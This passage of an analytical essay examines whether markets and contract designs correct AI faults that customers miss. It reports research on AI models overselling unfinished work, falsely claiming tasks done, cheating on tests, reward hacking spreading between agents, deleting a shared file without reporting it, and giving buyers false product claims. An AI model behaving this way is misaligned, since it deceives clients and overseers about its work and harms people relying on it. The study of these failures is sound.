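| Conlon and Schwardmann | Not tested | Not tested | Slightly more wanted | Slightly less wanted |

The two results are compatible, because demand could rise as AI moves from condemning users to flattering them the usual amount, then flatten or fall as flattery increases further. A developer deciding whether to reduce flattery needs to know the demand for balanced responses, but the balanced column is empty.

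The studies differ more seriously on whether sycophantic AI harms its users. Cheng and colleagues found that it made people surer of themselves and less willing to make amends, while Conlon and Schwardmann found that it improved decisions. But Cheng and colleagues compared two chatbots with opposite instructions and had no group that thought about the conflict without a chatbot, so their results can't show whether an ordinary chatbot leaves people worse off than none. Conlon and Schwardmann did have such a group, but their experiment didn't include people who had hurt a friend and wanted reassurance. Their participants were also less keen to consult AI on moral tasks than on tasks with a correct answer. The knife shop's questions about search phrases and sharpening angles are closer to tasks with a correct answer, but its owner's feelings about a draft may be closer to the moral ones.

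Sharma and colleagues found that disempowerment potential became more common in rated conversations during 2025, while Conlon and Schwardmann found no rise in sycophancy across models. Both can be true, because the first study tracked users' conversations and the second sent every model the same messages. The increase in the first study may have come from people telling Claude more about their personal lives, or from a change in who left ratings.

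Finally, Cheng and colleagues argue that market forces alone are unlikely to reduce the harm, while Conlon and Schwardmann argue that they aren't pushing towards more sycophancy. These claims are also compatible, since a market could hold flattery steady at a level that users like but that serves some of them badly. To test whether flattery keeps users subscribed, a developer could give some subscribers a more balanced model for several months and compare how many in each group renew.

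## Does commercial pressure fix faults that customers do not notice?

ChatGPT's users could see that the April 2025 update was flattering them, and OpenAI withdrew it within days of their complaints. People who work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers and users intend) disagree about whether commercial pressure also fixes faults that customers do not notice.

### Why the market might be enough

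Optimists argue that AI companies, like other businesses, lose customers to competitors if they don't give them what they want, and that the law limits what any of them can sell. These forces already shape chatbots, and optimists see no reason why that should stop when AI becomes more capable. They expect customers and regulators to influence the behaviour of future AI more than its builders' personal values do. But they concede that training the best models costs so much that only a few companies can do it, so an unhappy customer may have nowhere better to go.

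Another optimistic argument is that companies building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, have a financial reason to show that it is safe. A company could build AGI first and still be unable to sell it, because governments, journalists and its own board would be unlikely to accept a system with, say, a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose a new system would earn $100 billion, but there is a 50% chance that the authorities will block it unless the company can show that it is safe. A convincing demonstration of safety is then worth up to $50 billion on average, even to a company that cares only about profit.

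Critics reply that commerce rewards AI that appears to do what users want. A chatbot that threatens people loses customers, so its developer will train it to stop. The developer gains much less by finding a fault that no customer would have noticed. Training that removes the visible faults may leave the hidden ones in place, and the developer could then mistake the lack of complaints for success.

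Optimists can answer that they aren't relying on customers alone, since regulators and independent testers examine AI much more closely than customers do. This helps if the testers can recognise the fault, but not if nobody knows how to look for it or if politicians can't tell which experts to believe.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about how often serious faults escape notice. In 2022, two alignment researchers, John Wentworth and Paul Christiano, debated this using a portable air conditioner as an example.

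### One hose or two

A portable air conditioner stands inside the room and pushes heat out through a window. Wentworth's *Preregistration* (2022) explains that a two-hose model draws in outdoor air through one hose, heats it and blows it out through the other. A one-hose model heats air from the room and blows that out instead, so warm air from outside leaks in through gaps to replace it. This leakage, known as infiltration, undoes some of the cooling.

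A buyer might easily miss the fault in a single-hose air conditioner. The machine blows cold air out of the front, where everyone can feel it, but warm air enters the room somewhere else, and few people would blame the air conditioner for that. Wentworth noticed that the top-rated new air conditioner on Amazon had only one hose. He claimed that buyers would gladly pay for a second hose if they understood the problem, and that manufacturers leave it out because buyers don't understand it.

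Christiano thought that the loss was modest and that satisfied customers were probably right to be satisfied. He cited federal efficiency ratings and a test by the review site Wirecutter, which had run the same machine with one hose and with two and found little difference. But Wirecutter had measured the temperature only within six feet of the machine, and the federal rating gave 80% of its weight to a test in which the air outside was only 3°F warmer than the air inside, so infiltration hardly affected the result. Wentworth also found signs that manufacturers doubted whether one-hose models could survive a rating that fully counted infiltration. If so, experts understood the fault, but customers could learn little about it from the rating on the box.

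Alignment researchers cared about this question because they can't build an AGI just to see which problems they have overlooked, so they have to look for evidence elsewhere. Ordinary products offer plenty. If people usually notice and fix serious problems, researchers can rely more on gradual progress and existing institutions. Otherwise, researchers have to find the dangerous faults themselves, and may also miss some.

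The two men made different predictions about how far below the outdoor temperature each setup would keep a room. Christiano estimated the share of cooling that infiltration undoes as

(outside − inside) / (exhaust − inside),

where the exhaust is the hot air leaving through the hose. If it is 90°F outside and 80°F inside, and the exhaust is 130°F, each unit of air blown out removes 50 degrees' worth of heat and its replacement brings back 10, a loss of 20%. Christiano expected a somewhat larger loss in practice, of 25 to 30%. A one-hose machine would then do 70 to 75% of the cooling of a two-hose machine, so the second hose would make the temperature difference 33 to 43% larger (1/0.75 is about 1.33, and 1/0.70 about 1.43).

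Wentworth was about 90% confident that the improvement would be at least 50%, and his best guess was 100%. In his simple model, equal amounts of cold air from the machine and warm air from outside enter the room, which settles halfway between the two temperatures. Without the warm air, the room would settle at the cold air's temperature, which is twice as far below the outdoor temperature.

### What the test found

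Wentworth published his prediction and method in advance, then taped a second hose made of cardboard to his one-hose air conditioner. *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* (2022) gives the average difference between the outdoor temperature and his bedroom temperature.

| | One hose | Two hoses | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low fan | 20.6°F | 22.7°F | 10% |
| High fan | 18.7°F | 22.2°F | 19% |
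| Air conditioner off | 13.1°F | | |

The second hose made much less difference than either man had predicted, perhaps because most of the gap between indoor and outdoor temperatures had little to do with the air conditioner. Even with the machine off, the room stayed 13 degrees cooler than the air outside, as the last row shows. Cooler neighbouring rooms may have kept the temperature down, or the room may have needed more than an hour to warm up.

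In another analysis, Wentworth compared the room's temperature with the machine on and off. With the fan on high, one hose cooled the room by 2.6°F and two hoses by 5.1°F, about twice as much. Christiano's formula gave a similar answer once Wentworth put in the measured temperatures. With one hose, the exhaust had reached only 98 to 100°F, far below the 130°F that Christiano had assumed, so each unit of air leaving the room carried away less heat and infiltration undid a larger share of the cooling. The formula now predicted that a second hose would improve cooling by 75 to 180%, which means that using only one loses about 43 to 64% of the cooling that two would provide.

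The factor of two depends on how one allows for the weather. It was 85 to 88°F outside for most of the tests, but had dropped to 82°F by the evening, when Wentworth ran the test with the machine off. Subtracting that test's 13.1 degrees from the other figures in the table leaves 5.6 degrees for one hose and 9.1 for two on high fan, an improvement of about 60%. On low fan it leaves 7.5 and 9.6, an improvement of 28%. The subtraction is the better method if outdoor air sets the bedroom's temperature, but Wentworth suspected that neighbouring rooms do, which would make his method better. He chose his second analysis after the first had gone against him, and told readers to be suspicious of it for that reason.

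One commenter, who had built and shipped consumer products, objected that the cheaper setup "literally did the job it was designed to do". It had cooled the room to about 66°F, which is colder than most people want, so the commenter saw no reason to pay for more. The commenter estimated that the room would have been an uncomfortable 73°F without air conditioning, but this assumed afternoon weather. If it was 82°F outside during the evening test, the room would have been at about 69°F with the machine off and hardly needed cooling. In that case, the test is weak evidence of how well the setup would cool a hot room in a heatwave, when a second hose would matter most.

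Wentworth argued that a hose costs at most $20, on a machine that sells for $300 to $500, and would clearly be worth adding unless the improvement was well below 30%. The improvement was below 30% by the analysis he had announced in advance, and far above 30% by his later one. Other commenters pointed out that shops already sell two-hose models to people who want them. A one-hose design with a second hose simply added might also sell badly, because bargain hunters search for one-hose models and reviewers would compare it with better two-hose ones. Wentworth replied that he had never called the manufacturers irrational. They make more money by leaving out an improvement that buyers wouldn't notice, much like the hotels whose rivals gained nothing by exposing their hidden charges.

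The experiment couldn't settle this because it measured temperatures, while the claim was about what informed buyers would choose. A better test would be to explain infiltration to half of a group of shoppers and see whether they bought more two-hose machines than the other half.

### How little one product can prove

Even a clear result would have been weak evidence about products in general, because Wentworth had picked an example that suited his view, as he acknowledged beforehand. He thought he would have learned more from a failure, since it would have meant that even a hand-picked case didn't work.

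Afterwards he argued that such products can't be very rare, or he wouldn't have found one. The argument rules out less than it seems to. Suppose someone knows 50 products well enough to spot a serious hidden fault. If half of all products have such a fault, this person will almost certainly know of an example. If only one in 20 does, the chance is still 92%, so finding one example hardly helps to tell these two cases apart. It does count against a world where only one product in 1,000 is faulty, since the chance there is about 5%. Finding a fault in a product chosen at random would be far more informative, because it is ten times as likely if half of all products are faulty as if one in 20 is.

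Air conditioners are also an imperfect model for AI because AI, unlike an air conditioner, can be trained on its users' reactions. That training may make its faults harder for users to notice.

### Delegating work that you can't judge

Two years later, Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) traced their disagreements to a single belief. His best guess was that Christiano thinks it is generally easy to verify that somebody has solved a problem. If verification is easy, people can safely delegate work they couldn't do themselves, because they can check the result and reject it if it's bad. Wentworth thinks verification is often hard because buyers don't know what to look for. He expects that if he thoroughly researched almost any object in his house, such as the keyboard, the chair or the refrigerator, he would find a fault that makes his life worse and that he would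 have paid to fix.

The same belief affects their plans for AI. According to Wentworth, Christiano expects people to delegate much of alignment research to AI. Wentworth expects that research to be bad in ways its human overseers don't notice, though he thinks delegation has some chance of working.

One commenter replied that buyers have limited time and only want a purchase that makes life better, even though enough research could find a way to improve almost anything. This is a good defence of the buyer but a weaker one of the market. Ten hours of research, at $20 an hour, isn't worthwhile for a buyer if it leads to a chair worth only $50 more to them. But a manufacturer that sells 10,000 chairs could do the research once, for $200, and create $500,000 of benefit. If it skips the research because buyers wouldn't notice the difference, the market has failed in the way Wentworth describes.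 Another commenter suggested the narrower question of how often a product lacks a worthwhile improvement that its makers probably already know about.

The first commenter had also found that research into popular products mostly revealed clever features, whereas Wentworth expects it to reveal faults. Both were giving personal impressions. Wentworth agreed that his claim was testable, but thought a proper test would be expensive because someone would have to investigate many products in depth.

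A different reply is that checking work usually takes less effort than doing it. For example, anyone can check a completed sudoku in a minute or two, however long it took to solve. Computer scientists call the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly NP, and most believe that some of these problems are much harder to solve than to check. Wentworth answered that most practical problems aren't like this. He couldn't write a test of which refrigerator best serves his long-term values, even with unlimited computing power. Or suppose 100 people each make one part of a product, and the product fails if any part is faulty. After a failure, a worker may not be able to tell whether their own part caused it.

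A commenter pointed out that choosing a refrigerator is hard to verify only because the question is vague, but clients often ask vague questions. The knife shop's owner can check a sharpening angle against the manufacturer's instructions in a minute, much less time than it takes to write the article, but has no similar way to check whether the article is the best one for the shop.

Clients can sometimes protect themselves by recognising what they don't understand. Another commenter on Wentworth's post divided hard-to-verify work into work that reviewers know they can't follow and work that they wrongly believe they have understood. Reviewers can reject the first kind or ask for a simpler version. The second kind is more dangerous, but the commenter expected it to be rare with a good reviewer. However, experiments by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF made wrong answers more convincing suggest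 that it can become common when developers train a model on reviewers' approval.

Nobody could make everything they use, so people have to delegate, and delegation clearly works well enough for them to rely on it. A patient who can't judge a surgeon benefits because other surgeons can, and their profession has shared standards. A small business that asks an AI for a marketing plan usually has no such profession to rely on.

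### AI that oversells its work

*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, describes faults of the kind that worry Wentworth. In Greenblatt's experience, AI models oversold their work, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. They did this mostly on large or difficult tasks whose results were hard to check.

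Greenblatt's account draws on personal experience, mainly with two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and on other people's impressions. Greenblatt often gave the models tasks near the limit of their ability and left them to work alone for long periods. Greenblatt expected people who work closely with an AI on ordinary programming to see much less of these problems. Some people told Greenblatt that Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, oversold its work less but was also less competent at loosely specified tasks.

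In one case, Greenblatt asked a model to set up some new computers. The setup script failed and printed error messages, but the model reported that the job was done. In another, the model had to convert a program to a different way of running tasks. It added new versions of most of the functions without making the program use them. The existing tests still passed because they tested the old code. In its report, the model presented keeping the old code as a deliberate choice to keep everything compatible.

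When Greenblatt asked directly whether the model had completed all the instructions, it typically answered at once that it hadn't. A client who didn't know to ask this and read only the model's report would probably have accepted the work.

Greenblatt also had other AIs review the work. They caught many problems, but sometimes believed write-ups that overstated what the first model had achieved. They were much more likely to miss cheating if nobody had told them what kind to look for. Greenblatt roughly estimates that tailoring instructions and reviews to each fault resolved about 80% of one fault and 50% of another.

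Greenblatt suspects that the main cause is how developers grade hard-to-check tasks in training. Graders mark a model down for visible failures but may not notice the parts it skipped, so training rewards the model for skipping parts it might get wrong and not mentioning them. Greenblatt doesn't think the models are deliberately sabotaging anything, and says it is often unclear whether a particular failure comes from bad habits or a lack of ability.

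The post's most worrying claim for clients is that AI work may be improving faster in appearance than in substance. Suppose an AI does 50 out of 100 tasks properly, and the client catches 80% of the bad work. The client accepts 60 tasks, of which ten are bad. If a better model does 60 tasks properly but presents its failures more persuasively, so that the client catches only 40% of them, the client accepts 84 tasks, of which 24 are bad.

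| Out of 100 tasks | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Good work, all accepted | 50 | 60 |
| Bad work that the client catches | 40 | 16 |
| Bad work that the client accepts | 10 | 24 |
| Share of accepted work that is bad | 17% | 29% |

The developer sees the number of accepted tasks rise from 60 to 84. The client gets 10 more good pieces of work and 14 more hidden failures, and is worse off if each hidden failure does harm equal to more than about 71% of the value of a good piece. These numbers are invented, but they show how a better model could win more approval while serving a client less well.

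Greenblatt expects commercial incentives to help fix faults that are easy to notice and measure, because customers dislike unfinished work and AI companies want reliable models for their own research. Greenblatt is more sceptical about other faults. A company could collect better grades for the tasks that matter most to it and are fairly easy to check, but the improvement might not carry over to work on which even experts disagree. Greenblatt's main concern is research on the safety of very powerful AI, which has few paying customers. Writing is also hard to check, and Greenblatt often had the impression that the models were barely trying at it.

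### The forecasts and the evidence so far

Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the behaviour described in the post would be greatly reduced within a year, or at least no longer be among the main obstacles to using AI, including a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. These forecasts are for tasks as difficult for next year's models as Greenblatt's were for Opus 4.6, so the tasks get harder as the models improve. Greenblatt thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks that are very difficult to check.

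The year ends in April 2027, but several groups have already measured related behaviour. In July 2026, The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reported that five leading models had all taken banned shortcuts in cybersecurity tests run by the AI Security Institute, a British government body. When the testers asked about the shortcuts afterwards, the models called them wrong less than half the time. The institute counted an action as cheating if it broke an explicit rule or went outside the permitted scope. The automated monitor that looked for such actions may have missed some, so the true rates of cheating could be higher.

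By December, the best models seldom cheated on ordinary tasks. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should respect, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of files deleted a large file that another team was still using and filed no report. The table combines figures from the tracker with figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker.

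| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The low rates at the top fit Greenblatt's expectation that companies would deal with the measurable faults first. They don't show how much the models have improved since April, which would require figures for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on the same scenarios. The scenarios are also ordinary tasks for which the testers know what cheating looks like, whereas Greenblatt was describing difficult tasks where a reader of the report can't easily spot it. A model can also produce sloppy work and praise it without breaking any rule.

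The research organisation Epoch AI has tested the quality of AI's work on tasks from its own staff's jobs. Hong and colleagues recall that one of its researchers tried to automate his own work with AI in February, and the AI failed every task. Hong and colleagues ran their own test in October, covering six models and 11 tasks. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) summed up the verdict on whether AI could automate Epoch's work as "not yet".

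*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on another six models in November. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though they roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. A customer who compared their benchmark scores would have missed this 17-point difference. The tracker wouldn't have shown it either, because GPT-6.2 Astra cheated less often than Fable 5.2.

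Hong also found that on research tasks the models relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a problem for clients who hope to have one AI check another's work. Epoch's staff could see these faults because they know the jobs and graded the results by hand, but few clients can do the same.

AI agents did worse on still harder research. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempt used thousands of dollars' worth of computing and achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement. The article's subtitle is "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", which is close to Greenblatt's complaint.

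How often AI cheats also depends on what it expects the client to check. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any other agent's work. Of those that then saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated too. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. Among agents that had earlier seen a successful cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't.

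These rates may be a better guide to an inattentive client's risk than Gray Swan's rates, because a rule that accepts whatever passes the visible tests is close to a client's quick inspection. However, they come from agents that shared a record of one another's work, which a shop with a single chatbot does not have.

None of these tests measured whether developers lose customers over cheating or overselling. Gray Swan's tracker could help answer that, because it lets businesses look up faults they would probably never have noticed themselves. It launched on 1 December 2026, too recently to know whether customers are leaving the lowest-ranked models.

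## Which arrangements make payment follow the client's interests?

Publishing cheating rates is one way to tell buyers about faults they would otherwise miss. Buyers, sellers and marketplaces can also change who bears the cost of bad work, what triggers payment, and who judges the work and when. Each of these arrangements ties money to something observable, which gives sellers a reason to manipulate what is observed.

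### Liability, verifiability and reputation

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) tests AI sellers in a standard laboratory market that economists use to study credence goods. Four sellers set prices for four clients, and each client is equally likely to have a small or a serious problem. The cheap treatment costs the seller 2 and fixes only a small problem, while the expensive one costs 6 and fixes either. A solved problem is worth 10 to the client, and a client who hires nobody earns 1.6. Only the seller knows which problem the client has.

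A seller can undertreat a serious problem with the cheap treatment, overtreat a small one, or overcharge by billing for the expensive treatment after providing the cheap one. Liability requires the seller to solve the problem, which rules out undertreatment. Verifiability lets the client see which treatment the seller used, which rules out overcharging.

In theory, verifiability also discourages undertreatment, because clients can infer a seller's incentives from the prices. At prices of 3 and 7, a seller earns 1 on either treatment and has no reason to choose the wrong one. At 4 and 7, the seller earns 2 on the cheap treatment and 1 on the expensive one, so a selfish seller gives everyone the cheap one. Clients then pay 4 for an even chance of getting 10, an average gain of only 1, so they should stay out of the market.

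Erlei had people play as clients, for real money, against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was instructed to maximise the seller's earnings. When clients could verify which treatment they had received, Claude set prices of exactly 4 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one. It gave every client the cheap treatment unless it was liable for solving the client's problem. When it was liable, it solved every problem but always charged the price of the expensive treatment.

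| Rule | Clients' earnings, human sellers | Clients' earnings, AI sellers | Human sellers' earnings | AI sellers' earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| Verifiability | 8.6 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Liability | 10.1 | 7.6 | 5.2 | 12.4 |

These are totals for four players. Four clients who hired nobody would have earned 6.4, so without liability the AI sellers left clients worse off than if there had been no market. Liability fixed this, although the sellers took most of the gain.

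Nobody told the human sellers to be selfish, which explains part of the difference. Erlei therefore also let human sellers hand their decisions to the AI and choose its instructions. With no other rule in force, 53% of clients picked a selfish AI when they couldn't see the instructions, but only 11% did when they could. The share who picked an AI instructed to maximise the joint earnings of seller and client rose from 20% to 58%. The market achieved 74% of its potential value when the instructions were visible, compared with 52% when they were hidden. But a real seller could publish one set of instructions and use another, which the experiment didn't allow.

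*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) ran the market for 16 rounds with GPT-5.1 playing both sellers and clients. In the version with reputation, clients could recognise sellers they had used before but learned nothing from other clients. The table shows how often sellers undertreated serious problems. The human figures come from the 2011 experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter.

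| Sellers | No rule | Reputation | Verifiability | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 64% | 53% | 36% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated goal | 100% | 87% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-5.1, maximise own earnings | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, be fair to both sides | 2% | 5% | under 1% | 2% |
| GPT-5.1, maximise joint earnings | 6% | 3% | 3% | 13% |

Reputation and verifiability made people noticeably more honest but had little effect on the honesty of GPT-5.1, whose behaviour depended mostly on its instructions. With reputation, overcharging fell from 79% to 62% among people but rose from 62% to 100% for GPT-5.1 with no stated goal.

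The AI clients were partly to blame, because they chose mainly by price and kept returning to cheap sellers that had cheated them. When sellers were selfish, clients earned a total of $55 with reputation and $160 without it, and they would have earned $102 by staying out of the market. A shop that lets an AI agent choose its freelancers could have the same problem unless the agent tracks results and acts on them.

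Under verifiability without reputation, fair sellers earned more than selfish ones, about $0.85 each per round compared with $0.54. However, all four sellers in a market had the same instructions, so this doesn't show that a fair seller would earn more than selfish rivals.

Liability has the strongest support, since it removes undertreatment whatever the seller's motives. But sellers in these experiments could not break the rule, whereas in a real dispute the client has to prove that the work failed. The knife shop can show that a sharpening angle contradicts the manufacturer's instructions, but it can hardly prove that a better article would have sold more knives. A liable seller can also protect itself by promising very little or by selling the client a bigger job than necessary.

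### Quality labels

Clients who can't judge the work may still be able to use information about the seller. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 330 people. Participants judged whether skin marks were cancerous, whether to approve loans and whether hotel reviews were genuine. For each of 30 cases, they could decide themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%.

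Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy score, which was high for all the good systems but also for a third of the bad ones. A last group saw a second rating, for the quality of the system's training data, which exposed the remaining bad systems. The researchers varied the number of bad systems, which changes how much the accuracy score alone can help:

| Bad systems out of ten | Chance of a right answer, picking at random | Chance of a right answer, picking a high score |
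|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% |

The researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own. The score therefore makes AI worth using when six systems are bad, but when nine are bad, using even a high-scoring system is worse than deciding alone.

The results broadly followed this pattern. With the score, participants got about 1.2 more answers right per ten cases when three systems were bad and 0.8 more when six were. With nine bad systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The score helped people choose better systems but didn't change how often they used AI. Across the groups with and without scores, people handed AI about 60% of cases when three systems were bad and still handed it 33% when nine were.

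The group with full information could tell the good system from the nine bad ones with certainty. They still gave it only 57.7% of their cases, so each person got about five fewer right answers over the 30 cases than they could have. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, distrust of AI or a wish to stay in control could explain this. Even with accurate labels, then, buyers may keep doing work that a seller would do better.

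Unlike the buyer of an article, participants learned immediately whether each answer was right. But the researchers also replaced the pool of systems after every case, so participants couldn't find a good system and keep using it, the way a shop can keep hiring a good writer.

Sellers can game a label by doing well only on what it measures, or by publishing only their good scores. Erlei and colleagues note that public report cards in health care led some providers to be more selective about their patients. A writer with a published error rate could similarly turn down difficult subjects. A marketplace could make this harder by choosing articles at random, having an expert check them and comparing writers only on similar jobs.

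### Paying for results

Most AI companies charge by subscription or by the token, a small unit of text. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) points out that an agent paid per token earns more by giving long answers and reasoning unnecessarily, and can save money by secretly using a cheaper model. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) adds that subscriptions can reward a provider for lowering quality to cut costs, and notes that several prominent providers now promote charging for outcomes.

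Customer-service software already works this way. Intercom charges $0.99 when its AI agent, Fin, resolves a customer's question. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Intercom's guide to these charges, a question counts as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. Intercom calls the second case an assumed resolution and charges for it even if the customer left out of frustration. It doesn't charge if Fin detects the frustration and passes the customer to a person, and it cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for help.

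Suppose 1,000 people ask Fin about the knife shop's products in a month. Fin helps 600 of them, 150 give up and leave, and 250 ask for a person. The shop pays $742.50 for 750 resolutions, including $148.50 for the 150 customers who left without help. If a person became harder to reach and half of the 250 also gave up, Intercom would earn another $123.75. The shop can avoid some of these charges by setting rules for when Fin must hand a customer over. But Sher describes a case in which a customer asks for a person, then goes silent when Fin asks for details. The shop still pays if it has turned on the setting that collects those details.

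Zendesk, a competitor, treats silence more cautiously. Under the terms it introduced on 18 May 2026, it waits for 72 hours without a reply, then uses a language model to check whether the AI agent solved the problem. Only conversations that pass count against the client's allowance. This should catch many conversations that left customers frustrated, but the check relies only on the text. If the agent confidently gives the wrong sharpening angle and the customer says thanks, the conversation looks like a success. Zendesk supplies both the agent and the check, so it earns more if the check is lenient.

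A resolved case is therefore another proxy, and an agent can learn to exploit it. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) proposes never paying an agent for self-reported success, but warns that the agent may then optimise the review score instead of the task. It recommends random audits to limit this.

Intercom's prices for sales enquiries create a different incentive, which is to approve too many potential customers. It charges $9.99 for each person Fin marks as meeting the client's criteria and $0.99 for each person it marks as not meeting them. Intercom therefore earns about ten times as much from an approval, whether or not the person buys anything. The client could catch wrong approvals by checking the conversations against the criteria it wrote, but it would then be doing some of the work it paid Fin to do.

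Paying for results can reward the wrong behaviour, even when results are measured perfectly, if the client is free to leave. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) considers a client who pays for success and stops after the first one. The provider gets one payment however many attempts it makes. If a model costs c per attempt and succeeds with probability s, the provider spends c/s on average per success. In the paper's data, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 61% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50%, but Opus cost 3.36 times as much. If an attempt with Sonnet costs $1, a success costs the provider an average of $2 with Sonnet and about $5.50 with Opus, so the provider gains by quietly using Sonnet.

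This does little harm if the client can recognise success, since Sonnet takes 2 attempts on average and Opus takes 1.6. It does more harm if some apparent successes are wrong, because the cheaper model may also produce more of those.

Velasevic and colleagues base the payment on how strongly the whole record of results suggests that the provider used the better model rather than the cheap one. They design it so that using the better model is more profitable for the provider no matter when the client leaves. Paying only if every task succeeds doesn't achieve this. A client who leaves after the first failure pays nothing, so the provider might as well use the cheap model. Under their design, the client needs a reliable measure of quality at every step and has to offer more money when the two models' results are hard to tell apart.

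For commissioned work, the result also has to last, unlike the early visits to the mass-produced pages that Google penalised.

### Letting an AI read before buying

Some buyers need information more than finished work. The knife shop might want to know whether its site needs rebuilding, or which search phrases bring in buyers. The shop can't judge such information without seeing it, but after seeing it, the shop no longer needs to pay. In an earlier proposal, the Information Bazaar, the buyer's AI reads every offer, buys the useful ones and forgets the rest.

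Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, show that sellers can still profit by leaving things out. Suppose the buyer thinks an event has a 10% chance of happening. A seller knows one fact that would raise this estimate to 40% and another that would then lower it to 20%. The buyer values information by how much it expects its forecast to improve, using a logarithmic score:

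value = p ln(p/0.1) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/0.9)

Here p is the buyer's new estimate. The first fact alone seems to be worth 0.31 and both together only 0.04, so the seller withholds the second. (The paper's figures, 1.39 and 0.69, cover only the case where the event happens, but the incentive is the same.) Similarly, a keyword seller could tell the shop that 5,000 people a month search for a phrase but not that nearly all of them want a free video.

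The proposed solution lets the buyer's AI go back to the market before it decides. The AI asks whether anyone has information about the offer, and a rival can earn money by telling it about the videos. The AI can then ask for information about the rival's claim, and can repeat this up to a fixed depth.

The AI has to remember all the information it buys along the way. In the paper's example, a person is choosing between raw beans, boiled beans and rice. One seller warns that beans are toxic, and another offers the fact that boiling removes the toxins. If the AI used the second fact only to assess the warning and then forgot it, the person would avoid all beans and eat rice, although boiled beans are the best choice.

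Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that, before seeing the offers, a perfectly rational buyer would expect to do at least as well with this procedure as with any other in which decisions use only purchased information. They have built working software but report no trial with real buyers. Real AI buyers aren't perfectly rational, and sellers could write offers to appeal to these AI buyers, as Kong and colleagues did with product pages. Sellers also have to trust that the AI forgets what it doesn't buy.

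A similar method could improve the feedback that developers use to train models. One copy of a model gives the human rater advice. A second copy can add information that changes the rater's view of the advice, a third can respond to the second, and they continue until no copy is likely to gain by adding more. The rater then uses all the information provided to judge how much each copy's contribution improved the decision, and rewards it accordingly. If a copy gives attractive but misleading advice, another is likely to expose it.

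This can also suppress good advice. If the best advice has a misleading rebuttal that takes little effort to make but a great deal to answer, the first copy does better by giving weaker advice that nobody can attack. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh acknowledge this problem and hope to prove a limit on how much harm it can do.

### Judging later or with more expertise

A simpler way to improve feedback is to wait until people know how things turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared this delayed feedback with immediate feedback by training chatbots to advise shoppers. The chatbot knew the features of three products, but the shopper had to ask about them. A larger model played the shoppers and rated the chatbots.

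The researchers also scored how well each shopper really did. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked a required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so a shopper who paid $1,250 when $1,000 would have been enough scored 0.8.

When the chatbot was trained on ratings that shoppers gave straight after the conversation, their satisfaction rose but their average real benefit fell below zero, meaning that on average they would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the chatbot falsely said that two televisions had the 8K resolution a customer needed. When shoppers gave their ratings after seeing a simulated outcome of the purchase, satisfaction and real benefit both rose, and the chatbot admitted that none of the televisions had 8K. Liang and colleagues got similar results with restaurant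 and course advice, and a study with human participants also favoured the delayed ratings.

The simulation can help even if it makes mistakes, because it doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the shopper. Exaggerating may win the sale, but it won't improve the simulated television. Still, it's much easier to simulate whether a television has 8K than to simulate the effects of an article. To penalise an article for giving the wrong sharpening angle, the simulator would need the correct one, and a model could learn to exploit any information the simulator was missing.

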